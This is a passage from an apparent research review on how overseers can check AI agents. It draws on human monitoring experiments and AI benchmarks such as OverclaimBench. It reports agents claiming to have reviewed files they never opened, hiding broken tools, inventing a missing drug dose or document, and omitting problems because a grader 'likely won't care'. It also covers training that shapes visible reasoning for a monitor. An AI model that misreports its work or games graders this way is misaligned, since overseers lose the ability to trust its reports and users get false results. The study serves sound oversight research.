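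The effect might have been larger if the officers had understood the announcement better. Of the officers surveyed later, only 28% were sure that the calls covered their area, and 35% thought the calls did not. The officers do not seem to have concentrated on farmers whom the call center could reach. About 40% of farmers had no phone number on record, and they benefited about as much as the others. The village meetings may explain this, because an officer who organized a meeting well helped everyone who came.

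The phone answers matched the bank records for 88.6% of individual payments. But when Muralidharan and colleagues compared pairs of officers from the same district, the two sources gave different answers about which officer had performed better in 31% of cases, mostly because the call center had reached too few farmers per officer. They concluded that the phone-based ratings could help a manager decide whom to push harder, but perhaps not whom to suspend or promote. Similarly, an overseer who has made only a few spot checks on each of two AI agents may know about several bad reports without knowing which agent is worse.

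### Behind the curtain

*The Transparency Paradox* (Ethan Bernstein, 2012) describes a large mobile phone factory in China where watching workers less made them more productive. Managers could easily see the production lines. Observers who joined the lines as ordinary workers discovered that their colleagues knew faster ways to do some tasks than the official procedure, but switched back to it when a manager came near. The workers found it easier to hide a good method than to explain it and risk trouble for breaking the rules.

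Bernstein then put curtains around a few randomly chosen lines so that managers couldn't see them, and output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%. Workers behind the curtains could use the methods they had been hiding, try out new ones and solve small problems together without interruption.

The managers gave up watching the workers' actions but could still count the phones each line produced. As in Prat's model, watching actions can do harm even where measuring results does not. But Bernstein's result depended on workers having useful knowledge and a reason to hide it. In the Indonesian villages, more privacy would presumably have made it easier to steal gravel.

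### Why some checks worked, and what applies to AI agents

The successful checks each compared a specific claim with a measurement. In Gujarat the claim was a pollution reading, in Indonesia it was the amount spent on a road, and in Telangana it was that farmers had received their money. The people being checked also had reason to expect that someone would act on the result, even if only by reading it aloud at a village meeting or passing it to a supervisor. The hospital executives started with an open question, and on average a work area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. The phone factory's managers had a standard, but it was an official procedure slower than the workers' own, and close observation held the workers to it.

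This pattern comes from comparing very different experiments. None of them randomly assigned some overseers to test specific claims and others to look around, so the explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test. Still, it suggests that the ticket developer would probably do better to check the claim that the system reviewed all 60 files against the list of files opened than to browse the transcripts for anything odd. If she finds the six unread refund files, she can send an agent back to read them or delay the release.

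The engineers in Gujarat found false readings even at the plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't know that anyone would check. An overseer can detect an agent's false claims in the same way, whatever its motives, but deterrence depends on how the agent responds to the prospect of a check. The officers in Telangana worked harder because they expected the calls, and the Indonesian officials stole less because they expected an audit. An AI agent may not change its behavior when it expects a check, so an overseer shouldn't use the 8-point fall in missing money or the 80% fall in false pollution reports to predict how much more honest her agents will become if she starts checking them.

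The hospital staff's resentment seems unlikely to carry over to AI agents, which presumably have not been hoping for someone to fix problems like those in the medication room. The phone workers hid their methods because they knew who was watching and feared the consequences. Training could produce similar behavior in a model without any fear, because rewarding the model for how its visible reasoning looks to a monitor can change what it writes in that reasoning.

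Training could also produce a shift like the one toward hiring relatives in Indonesia. If developers reward a model for opening every file it claims to have reviewed, it could learn to open all 60 files and read only the first few lines of each. This would not require any intent on the model's part, because the reward would depend only on opening the files. The engineers who dug up the roads avoided a similar problem by measuring the gravel itself, and developers can avoid it by scoring the model on whether it finds planted defects.

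Human motives still matter in oversight because people decide which transcripts to read. If Gonzalez and colleagues are right that Indonesian villagers left the monitoring to the auditors, two developers who share responsibility for a release may each read less because they expect the other to do the reading. Assigning each developer specific transcripts would make it harder for both to skip the same one.

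## Experiments on whether agents report their own work accurately

The payments subagent in the ticket example did not mention the six files it left unread. In experiments, real agents have made this kind of omission anywhere from almost never to almost always. Much of the difference depends on whether the agent ran into a visible failure or just stopped early.

### Five reviews that agents could have finished

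Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files) and a pre-release check of a payments service (221 files). In the other two, the agent reviews 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's work from 519 documents. Each set of files fits within any of the proprietary models' context windows. In the prompts, they put no pressure on the agent and asked it to explain how it had scoped its review.

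Each set of files contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. Before any run, Smyth and colleagues listed every line an agent would need to see to recognize each defect. They also confirmed that a model reported the defect when given only the relevant files.

The experiment ran each of twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were proprietary models, each in its developer's own coding tool, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, running in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program then worked out from each transcript which files the agent had touched, using a lenient rule that counted a file as touched on the basis of a single unique line.

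Even by that rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the reports from those runs with the lists of untouched files and classed 622 of the reports (80.4%) as misleading.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
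| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Among incomplete runs, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it did not disclose the gap in another 54. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Some reports disclosed the gap clearly. After reading 74 proofs line by line, Opus 5 told the user that 113 unread proofs in one folder were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

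An overseer doesn't know in advance which runs are incomplete, so she needs to know how often a report that mentions no gap is right. If all 366 complete runs produced such reports, the total was 988 reports, and only 37% of them came from agents that had touched every file.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. This is probably because they had read less, not because of the claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the rest. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, but they had warned their users. The four groups also contain different mixes of tasks, so the table can't isolate the effect of overclaiming.

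Reading the right file doesn't guarantee a sound review either. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly, without mentioning the change, and approved the proof. In those runs it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. An overseer with a list of opened files would not have caught this, because the model had opened the file.

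The lenient rule makes agents look better than they were. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but received only 57% of the lines. It told the user that it had read all the proofs, and the rule counts the run as complete. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

The choice of tasks has the opposite effect. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files large and tangled, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also used only five tasks, and 20 runs of the same task can't show what would happen on a different one. The 80.4% figure is therefore evidence about long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be used to estimate the rate for everyday requests. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against it, yet Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports.

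Using a model as the judge seems a smaller problem. Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report had overclaimed or only failed to mention the gap, and either would make it misleading. But a judge can make the same mistake eight times, so the agreement is evidence of consistency, not accuracy. The paper quotes seventeen reports beside what the agent had opened, so readers can check some verdicts, though these are the clearest cases.

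### When agents have to use subagents

In the main test, the agents decided for themselves whether to start subagents, so comparing runs with and without subagents could be misleading. Smyth and colleagues therefore ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI another 1,200 times on the same tasks. In half of the runs, they told the agent to give substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine the findings, and in the other half, to do everything itself. Files that only a subagent had touched still counted.

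When agents used subagents, the average share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the runs that stayed incomplete, the share of misleading reports also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%, with individual models ranging from 83% to 100%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty.

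Incomplete runs with and without subagents are hard to compare, because the instruction to use subagents also changed which runs stayed incomplete. There were 342 incomplete runs without subagents and 195 with them, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Subagents may have finished the work in runs where the agent would otherwise have admitted a gap. That would leave a higher share of misleading reports among the remaining runs, even if using subagents did not make agents more likely to mislead.

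Counting all 600 runs in each group avoids this problem. The counts follow from the paper's percentages.

| What the system did | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 66 | 12 |
| Left files untouched and did not disclose it | 69 | 85 |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |

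With subagents, misleading reports fell by 93, from 276 to 183, and honest admissions fell by 54. These drops add up to the 147 additional runs that touched every file. So the whole change could have come from systems finishing the work more often, without any of them becoming less likely to admit a gap.

The same totals are also consistent with a loss of honesty. Some orchestrators that would have admitted a gap in their own reading may not have disclosed gaps in their subagents' reading, while a larger number of other runs finished. The rise in undisclosed gaps from 69 to 85 fits this explanation, since an orchestrator can't disclose an omission it never learned about. For Claude Sonnet 5, misleading reports rose slightly, from 45 to 48 out of 100 runs, though that may be chance. An experiment could separate the two explanations by fixing the gap in advance, so that a lone agent and an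 orchestrator with subagents have the same unread files to disclose.

The result is better for an overseer than the 93.8% suggests. Again assuming that complete runs reported no gap, a report of no gap was right 48% of the time without subagents and 69% with them. But only 12 of the 195 incomplete runs included a report of the gap, so she can't rely on a layered system to identify the files she needs to check.

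### Tasks that agents could not finish

In OverclaimBench, an agent could avoid a misleading report by doing all the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that option in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* by giving 11 models 200 tasks that no agent could complete as requested, because a tool was broken or missing, or a file was irrelevant or did not exist. An agent could still report honestly by explaining what had gone wrong.

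When the file-reading tool was broken, the models failed to report the problem 62.5% of the time on average. When the user asked them to download a document that did not exist, the models hid the failure 60.7% of the time, and in 45% of runs they wrote a fake version of the document. In one run, an agent searched for a drug's dose and its log recorded "Dose found: None". It then chose a specific dose and gave the user a plausible explanation for it.

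Guo and colleagues call this upward deception, after research on employees who mislead their superiors. Their formal definition covers any final report that makes the task look more successful than the transcript does, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

The form of the request had a large effect on how often the models concealed a failure. Many of the tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to explain a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of runs that concealed the failure fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In another test with the same three models, they added an instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual, which reduced concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%. Both changes are easy for an overseer to make, but neither makes the report reliable enough to accept unchecked.

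Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, reused these tasks with small open-weight models and had people classify the reports. With a neutral prompt, Gemma3-12B falsely reported success in 57.9% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 73.6%. Telling the model not to give up easily made no difference for Gemma and raised the rate for Qwen to 80.9%. An instruction to report limitations lowered the rate to 37.7% for Gemma and 33.1% for Qwen. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception under pressure than under neutral instructions in all three of its task types. In one case, the prompt warned that an honest report of unfinished code would bring an immediate penalty. Pressure may have had more effect in *DecepEval* because a threat like this is much more specific than encouragement to persevere.

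Xu and colleagues also tried to correct reports before the user saw them. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the classifier estimated more than a 50% chance that the report would be false, the software asked the agent to check its claims against what it had done. This reduced false reports by about 41 percentage points on average. Adding the honesty instruction lowered the rates to 14.0% for Gemma and 9.8% for Qwen. Part of the gain may come from asking the agent to check again, which any overseer could do, but the classifier needs access to the model's internals, which users of proprietary models don't have.

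These experiments deliberately put obstacles in the agent's way. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) instead analyzed existing tests in which agents sometimes failed without such obstacles. He compared the agent's closing message with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases such as an agent telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund.

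The agents failed in 1,730 of the conversations. False success accounted for 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check some of the results, for example by looking at their own device. The low rate in telecom is encouraging for direct observation. But the telecom tasks also differed from the others in other ways, and Advani acknowledges that researchers would need more settings like telecom to establish the cause.

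These percentages are shares of failed conversations, and most conversations succeeded. Of all 9,876 conversations, 616 (about 6%) ended in false success. By the same measure, 55% of OverclaimBench runs ended in a misleading report. An overseer who confuses a share of failures with a share of all runs could overestimate or underestimate the number of bad reports by a large factor.

Advani identified false success by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and people who checked 200 of the failures agreed with his labels 91.5% of the time. In a second set of tests, on tasks such as managing payments and calendars, 75.8% of the failed runs in which agents explicitly recorded an outcome were false successes. But these runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so they are weaker evidence about current agents.

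### Tests by the developers

Developers have published much lower rates. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, Anthropic describes a test of whether the model summarizes coding work honestly. The model receives a transcript with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and a request to summarize what it did. The transcripts come from training runs in which an earlier model misled the user at this point. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failures.

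Digital Applied (2026), a website that analyzed the card, lists dishonest-summary rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. These figures agree with Anthropic's description, which puts earlier models above 50% and Fable 5 slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than every other version tested. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 produced misleading reports in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs, or 75%.

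Both results can be right, because the two experiments measure different kinds of honesty. When a test fails, an error message appears in the transcript, and the model only has to mention it. No message appears when an agent skips a file, so to disclose the omission it has to compare what it opened with everything it was supposed to open, perhaps after hundreds of steps. A model could learn to mention every error it sees and still not notice that it had skipped 59 files.

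The model in Anthropic's test also didn't do the work it summarizes, and it can't go back to finish the task. The transcripts are shorter than those of similar failures in real use. Anthropic calls this and related tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less predictive of behavior on the long tasks where Claude is most likely to fail in this way. It still expects the ranking of models on the summary test to predict how they compare in real use.

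If this explanation is correct, current models are more likely to report the ticket developer's failed library scan than her six unread refund files, so she would do better to spend her time checking claims of completeness. But the evidence comes from separate tests with different prompts. An experiment that put a visible error and an unread file in the same run would be a better test.

Other tests by Anthropic are even less informative about coverage. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model flagged planted flaws in a small data-analysis project every time. The model also reached the right conclusion on every problem in a test of careful investigation, where the evidence might tempt a model to shut down a healthy computer. But the right answer in that test was always to do nothing, so a hesitant model can score well without investigating thoroughly. Anthropic says this is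 why Opus 4.7 scored better than Mythos 5.

In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged them relatively harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit only thinly covered very long tasks and systems with several agents, the conditions in which OverclaimBench found many misleading reports.

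One of Anthropic's tests suggests that an overseer can learn more with little effort by asking an agent a direct question before opening its transcript. The test left answers to problems where models might find them, then checked whether the models disclosed that they had seen the answers. Even when explicitly instructed to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of cases. But when a follow-up message asked directly, Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. The ticket developer could similarly ask, "Which files did you not open?", though she would still have to compare the answer with the log. Smyth and colleagues deliberately asked no follow-up questions, so their results don't show how well this would work for unread files.

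### Why training might produce overclaiming

Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders reward work that looks finished, so an agent may score higher by falsely claiming to have completed a task than by admitting that it hasn't. This extends the problem Lang and colleagues analyzed to include what the agent tells the grader.

There is good evidence that confident reports can fool graders. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service conversations. Messages that asserted success raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness.

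A second piece of evidence is that models can learn to prioritize what a grader favors. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward, but the experiment didn't measure whether those versions also overclaimed.

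OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, according to Smyth and colleagues. It then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for reporting failure. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never hid the failure when the requested document did not exist, but it hid a broken file-reading tool 62.5% of the time. The later GPT-5.6 models produced misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training may therefore have taught models to report that some tasks are impossible, but not to report that they left a possible task unfinished.

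Anthropic has also looked for signs of this inside its models, using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short phrases. In one run, Claude Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that it might count a receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would mention the overlap, but it gave the double-counted total in its final report without a note. At the same point, the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's visible text had mentioned a grader. Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false readings. Anthropic also selected this case as a striking example, so it can't show how often models leave out a problem for this reason.

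Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't require any grader to have rewarded a false report. Suppose the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported. A model that learned "report that the work is done" would then earn the same score as one that learned "do the work and report it accurately". The two would behave differently only on longer tasks, where finishing the work takes more effort than saying it is finished. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

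The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. Smyth and colleagues report that the research organization METR found cheating concentrated in its hardest tasks, which fits both explanations. Advani found higher rates of false success claims on easier tasks, where agents said they had finished after very little exploration. The two findings may be compatible, since METR counted cheating and Advani counted false claims among failures, but difficulty alone doesn't explain overclaiming.

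The way developers assign rewards may also contribute. Training often gives one score to an entire run, so a high score for a run that looks successful can reinforce every step in it, including a false statement that nobody checked. Guo and colleagues suggest that weak signals of failure also contribute. A broken tool often returns only a short error message, and the model may treat it as a minor obstacle and fill in the missing information.

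Training on short tasks may partly explain why agents stop reading early. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which such training led agents to stop even when they could have continued. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which Mythos 5 was told to search a collection of papers exhaustively but made one search, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped. Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating its text budget as nearly exhausted, although a counter showed that it had 2.43 million tokens (small pieces of text) left. A developer might reduce the number of gaps by fixing this kind of early stopping, without making the model any more likely to disclose the gaps that remain.

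Developers could distinguish the two main explanations by searching their training records for false claims of completion that earned high scores. If they found many, they would need graders who compare the report with the transcript. If they found almost none, better graders would have little to correct, and the models would instead need training on tasks long enough that they tend to stop early.

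## Experiments on summaries passed between models

How faithfully a model summarizes another agent's transcript depends heavily on the method. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of summarizing transcripts with the same model. When a program checked each entry against the transcript, the summaries scored 0.816 out of 1 for faithfulness. When the model wrote the whole summary by itself, they scored 0.061.

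### What the faithfulness score measures

The checked method first splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step of the run, the model proposes which requirements the agent was treating as settled and which lines of the transcript support that. A program discards any proposal that doesn't point to a suitable line, then labels each requirement by fixed rules. It labels a requirement "ungrounded" if the agent treats it as settled without supporting evidence. In the ticket run, the library scan should get that label, since the subagent called it clean after the scanner had quit with an error.

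For comparison, the model filled in the same blank form from the same transcript and requirements, but without any checks. A human annotator had independently completed the form for 32 transcripts of agents answering questions. A summary's score is the share of the annotator's entries that it got right. Each entry covers one requirement at one step, and a single mistake makes the whole entry wrong, even if the model described the agent's action correctly and only cited the wrong line. Of the unchecked forms, 74% scored zero.

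So a score of 0.061 does not mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false. Vineis and colleagues also turned the forms into short narratives. People judged 27 of the 31 narratives based on unchecked forms to be at least partly faithful to the transcript, but found only 48% of them complete enough.

An overseer is more likely to paste a transcript into a chatbot and ask for an account of it. When the experiment tested this approach, people rejected 12 of 26 narratives as unfaithful, but rejected none of those based on checked forms. A model judge approved of the overall quality of 83% of the narratives written straight from the transcript, while people approved of 22%.

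The effect of length is less certain. For one type of agent, the unchecked forms averaged 0.116 on runs of up to ten steps and zero on runs of more than 30, but the second figure comes from only three forms. The checked forms scored 0.902 and 0.940 on the same two groups. A count of failures across 548 transcripts provides better evidence. In 99 cases, the model could not produce a narrative straight from the transcript even after 20 attempts, sometimes because the transcript was too long for it to process. The checked method never failed, probably because it works through a transcript step by step.

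The checked forms did worst, at 0.644, on eight transcripts that contained mostly the agent's reasoning and no explicit tool calls. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a program can't match a claim to an action that the transcript doesn't contain. All of these results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and a stronger model might do much better without the checks.

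### Which details disappear first

In a layered system, a summary often goes to another model, which summarizes it again. Researchers study this with versions of the telephone game, in which each player passes on what the last one said. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that biases too small to matter in one output can grow along a chain and shift texts toward a typical length or tone.

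In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured which facts survive when models pass a message along a chain. They wrote a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. The first model received the article with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent, which received only that message and the same instruction. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each, all with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash.

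On average, 8.8 of the 26 details reached the end. The name of the city survived in every chain, the dates 35% of the time and the council's vote count 30%. Half of the hedges, such as the warning that the budget was "likely to increase", were gone after one step. Percentages and direct quotations also disappeared within the first few steps, but the project's cost and quantities such as the number of libraries usually survived. The models seem to have dropped the details a reader would need to judge the story while keeping those that identified it.

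In the ticket run, the payments subagent might have written that it found no serious problems in the 14 files it read. If the orchestrator drops "in the 14 files it read", the accurate statement becomes misleading. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) documented this kind of change in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, even when asked to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

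A text can lose its hedges without becoming more confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed along ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so the tentative ones became firmer and the certain ones milder. An overseer at the end of such a chain could hardly tell from the wording whether the first agent had proved something or guessed it. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a similar problem in a system that interviews a person and later answers questions on their behalf. The system presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

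A point can also be lost because of the other points in the same text. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, models passed on arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes. An environmental argument classed as weak kept 34% of its content when it was passed on alone, but only 14% when it was in a text with three other arguments. Similarly, a small doubt about refunds could be more likely to drop out of a report that also describes a serious flaw in the login code.

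People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. A final report's polish is therefore not evidence that it kept most of the original information.

### Whether the loss compounds

The library story lost about two-thirds of its 26 details in the first 20 steps, and then the number leveled off at about nine. If the early rate of loss had continued, fewer than one detail would have survived all 100 steps. But by the time the number leveled off, the message had shrunk to about 50 words, and it contained little that a model with the same instruction would omit as unimportant. This resembles the case in which every layer would drop the same findings, so the later layers remove little more.

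Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found the same pattern in a harsher test. They had models translate English texts into other languages and back, up to 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver had to pay a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

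In the most complicated chain, the text passed through four other languages each round. Its score for factual agreement with the original, where 1 is perfect, fell by about a quarter each round, reaching 0.054 after ten rounds. Over the next 90 rounds it fell only to 0.04, perhaps because so little agreement remained.

Texts that went through French degraded much more slowly than those that went through Thai. When the researchers reduced the randomness of the model's word choices almost to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also reduced the loss. But when models rephrased texts in English, the loss was steadier and had not clearly leveled off after 100 rounds.

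The early part of these curves matters most for a layered system, because a finding usually passes through only a few agents. The illustrative figure of 80% retention per layer would greatly exaggerate the loss over 100 steps, but it could be too high or too low for the first three. It would greatly overestimate the retention of hedges, which had a half-life of one step.

A better-worded request won't recover details that have already been lost. At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the information to a human reader, and the average number of details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8.

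### Passing on conclusions instead of facts

A subagent can also lose information by reporting an accurate conclusion without the facts behind it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a customer who ordered a cable connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it has seen. An orchestrator that receives only these estimates learns nothing about whether the right connector arrived, but it would know if it received the two types.

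In one test, the agents had to decide whether products met orders that specified a connector, a capacity and a temperature. Combining the agents' probability estimates by formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave it in all 60. Two of the three models had calculated their own probabilities perfectly, so their entire loss in accuracy came from sending probabilities instead of specifications. The result illustrates Blackwell's theorem, since each estimate was a garbling of what one agent saw and omitted how the two observations fitted together, which the answer depended on.

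The same could happen with the ticket site. The accounts subagent might judge a function safe because it assumes the payments code checks the user's identity, while the payments subagent might judge its own code safe because it assumes the accounts code does. Both could report "no serious problems", and only someone who compared the two assumptions would find the flaw.

Telling the sender what the receiver needs can help. In a second task, one agent had a table of up to 64 service decisions and another knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the agents answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. They answered all 100 when the second agent first asked for the entry it needed. But writing the table more compactly worked equally well without a question, so the advantage of asking came from the tight limit on length.

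A model can receive all the information it needs and still get the answer wrong. One model was given an entire table of 1,024 entries and found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. When allowed more reasoning, it found the right entry in all 25. Because these puzzles have exact answers, it is possible to tell whether an error came from the message or from the model reading it. But the puzzles are artificial, so they can't show how often either problem occurs in code reviews.

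### Errors that become harder to recognize

A chain can also carry a mistake forward and make it look better supported. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, illustrate this with Boeing's cost of goods sold. One agent wrongly writes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and a third attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The final reviewer finds the account consistent and approves it.

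They tested this by planting 346 wrong figures in the output of the first of four agents that together wrote financial reports. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. A model judge without the source documents flagged 72.0% of the wrong figures after the first agent, 60.4% after the second, 53.2% after the third and 50.9% after the last. Again the largest drop came at the first handoff. Some of this decline may be harmless, because a wrong figure that an agent leaves out can no longer be flagged. In a later test with a different model, about 40% of the planted figures were missing from the final report although nobody had checked for them.

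That later test also compared the timing of checks. A program with access to the correct figures checked the text at each of the three handoffs and passed corrections to the next agent. The share of planted errors that appeared in the final report fell from 60.7% to 16.2%. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%.

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether it happens, because a check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place. But their end check could only detect errors, and no later agent could correct them, so the check could not have lowered that percentage. A developer who finds a wrong figure in a final report can send the report back. The experiment is good evidence for checking the first handoff against the source, but only weak evidence against checking the last one.

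### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Agents that divide a job can also produce a bad result because no single agent looks at the combined work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team with a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents were versions of Claude.

In the first job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100 would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

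Teams usually sacrificed more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Developers therefore can't use tests of a model working alone to predict how a team of the same model will behave.

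Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tried the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and attempted a fix. It had to support each entry with a quotation. Teams tested the program and noticed harm less often than single agents did, and team members that noticed harm were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to a colleague. Adjusting for these behaviors reduced the average gap between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4 in the sepsis job, but only from 12 to 10 in the recommender job, a reduction that could be due to chance.

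The sepsis result is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. But the researchers didn't assign the behaviors at random, so something else about a run could have produced both the testing and the safer program. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced what it searched for. The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the correct balance, although a hospital with little money might choose a different one.

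Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. Teams did best when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part, and every agent had a document with the safety requirements. Together, these changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points and the recommender's safety score by 9 points, compared with an ordinary team. Adding only the safety lead helped a great deal with catching sepsis but hardly at all with the recommender.

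This limits what an overseer can learn from transcripts. If no agent ran the finished program, no transcript contains its failure, but she can notice that the test is missing and run it herself. Likewise, no subagent in the ticket run had the job of confirming that the system had read all 60 files. The developer could assign that job to one agent, though Srinivasan and colleagues measured the safety of the product, not the accuracy of the final report.

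### Teams with a hidden coordinator

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports that a team's behavior can change without any sign in its output. The experiment consisted of 365 runs with groups of five agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had an open leader, some had no leader, and some had a hidden orchestrator whose edits reached the other agents as updates to team policy.

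In one task, the groups discussed a threatening situation in a shared residence. Each agent could speak publicly or write a private monologue. Fukui combined the share of private monologue with counts of protective and sexual words into a "dissociation index". In the half of the discussions where agents also received detailed ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher on this index than groups with an open leader. Monologue made up 44% of the orchestrators' actions, compared with 11% for the agents they coordinated.

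A simpler explanation is that the orchestrators said less in public because, according to their instructions, the other members could not directly see their statements. Nobody tested whether the index, which counts words, reflects anything like dissociation.

In the other task, groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group found at least one, and across 125 runs there were only three misses. Fukui takes this as evidence that tests of output can overlook changes inside a team. But the scoring searched for keywords, and it also registered hits in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors. Hits for the two technical errors were much rarer in those reviews, so the groups probably did find those errors. Hits for the third, a privacy problem, were common with or without the error because agents discussed privacy in both cases.

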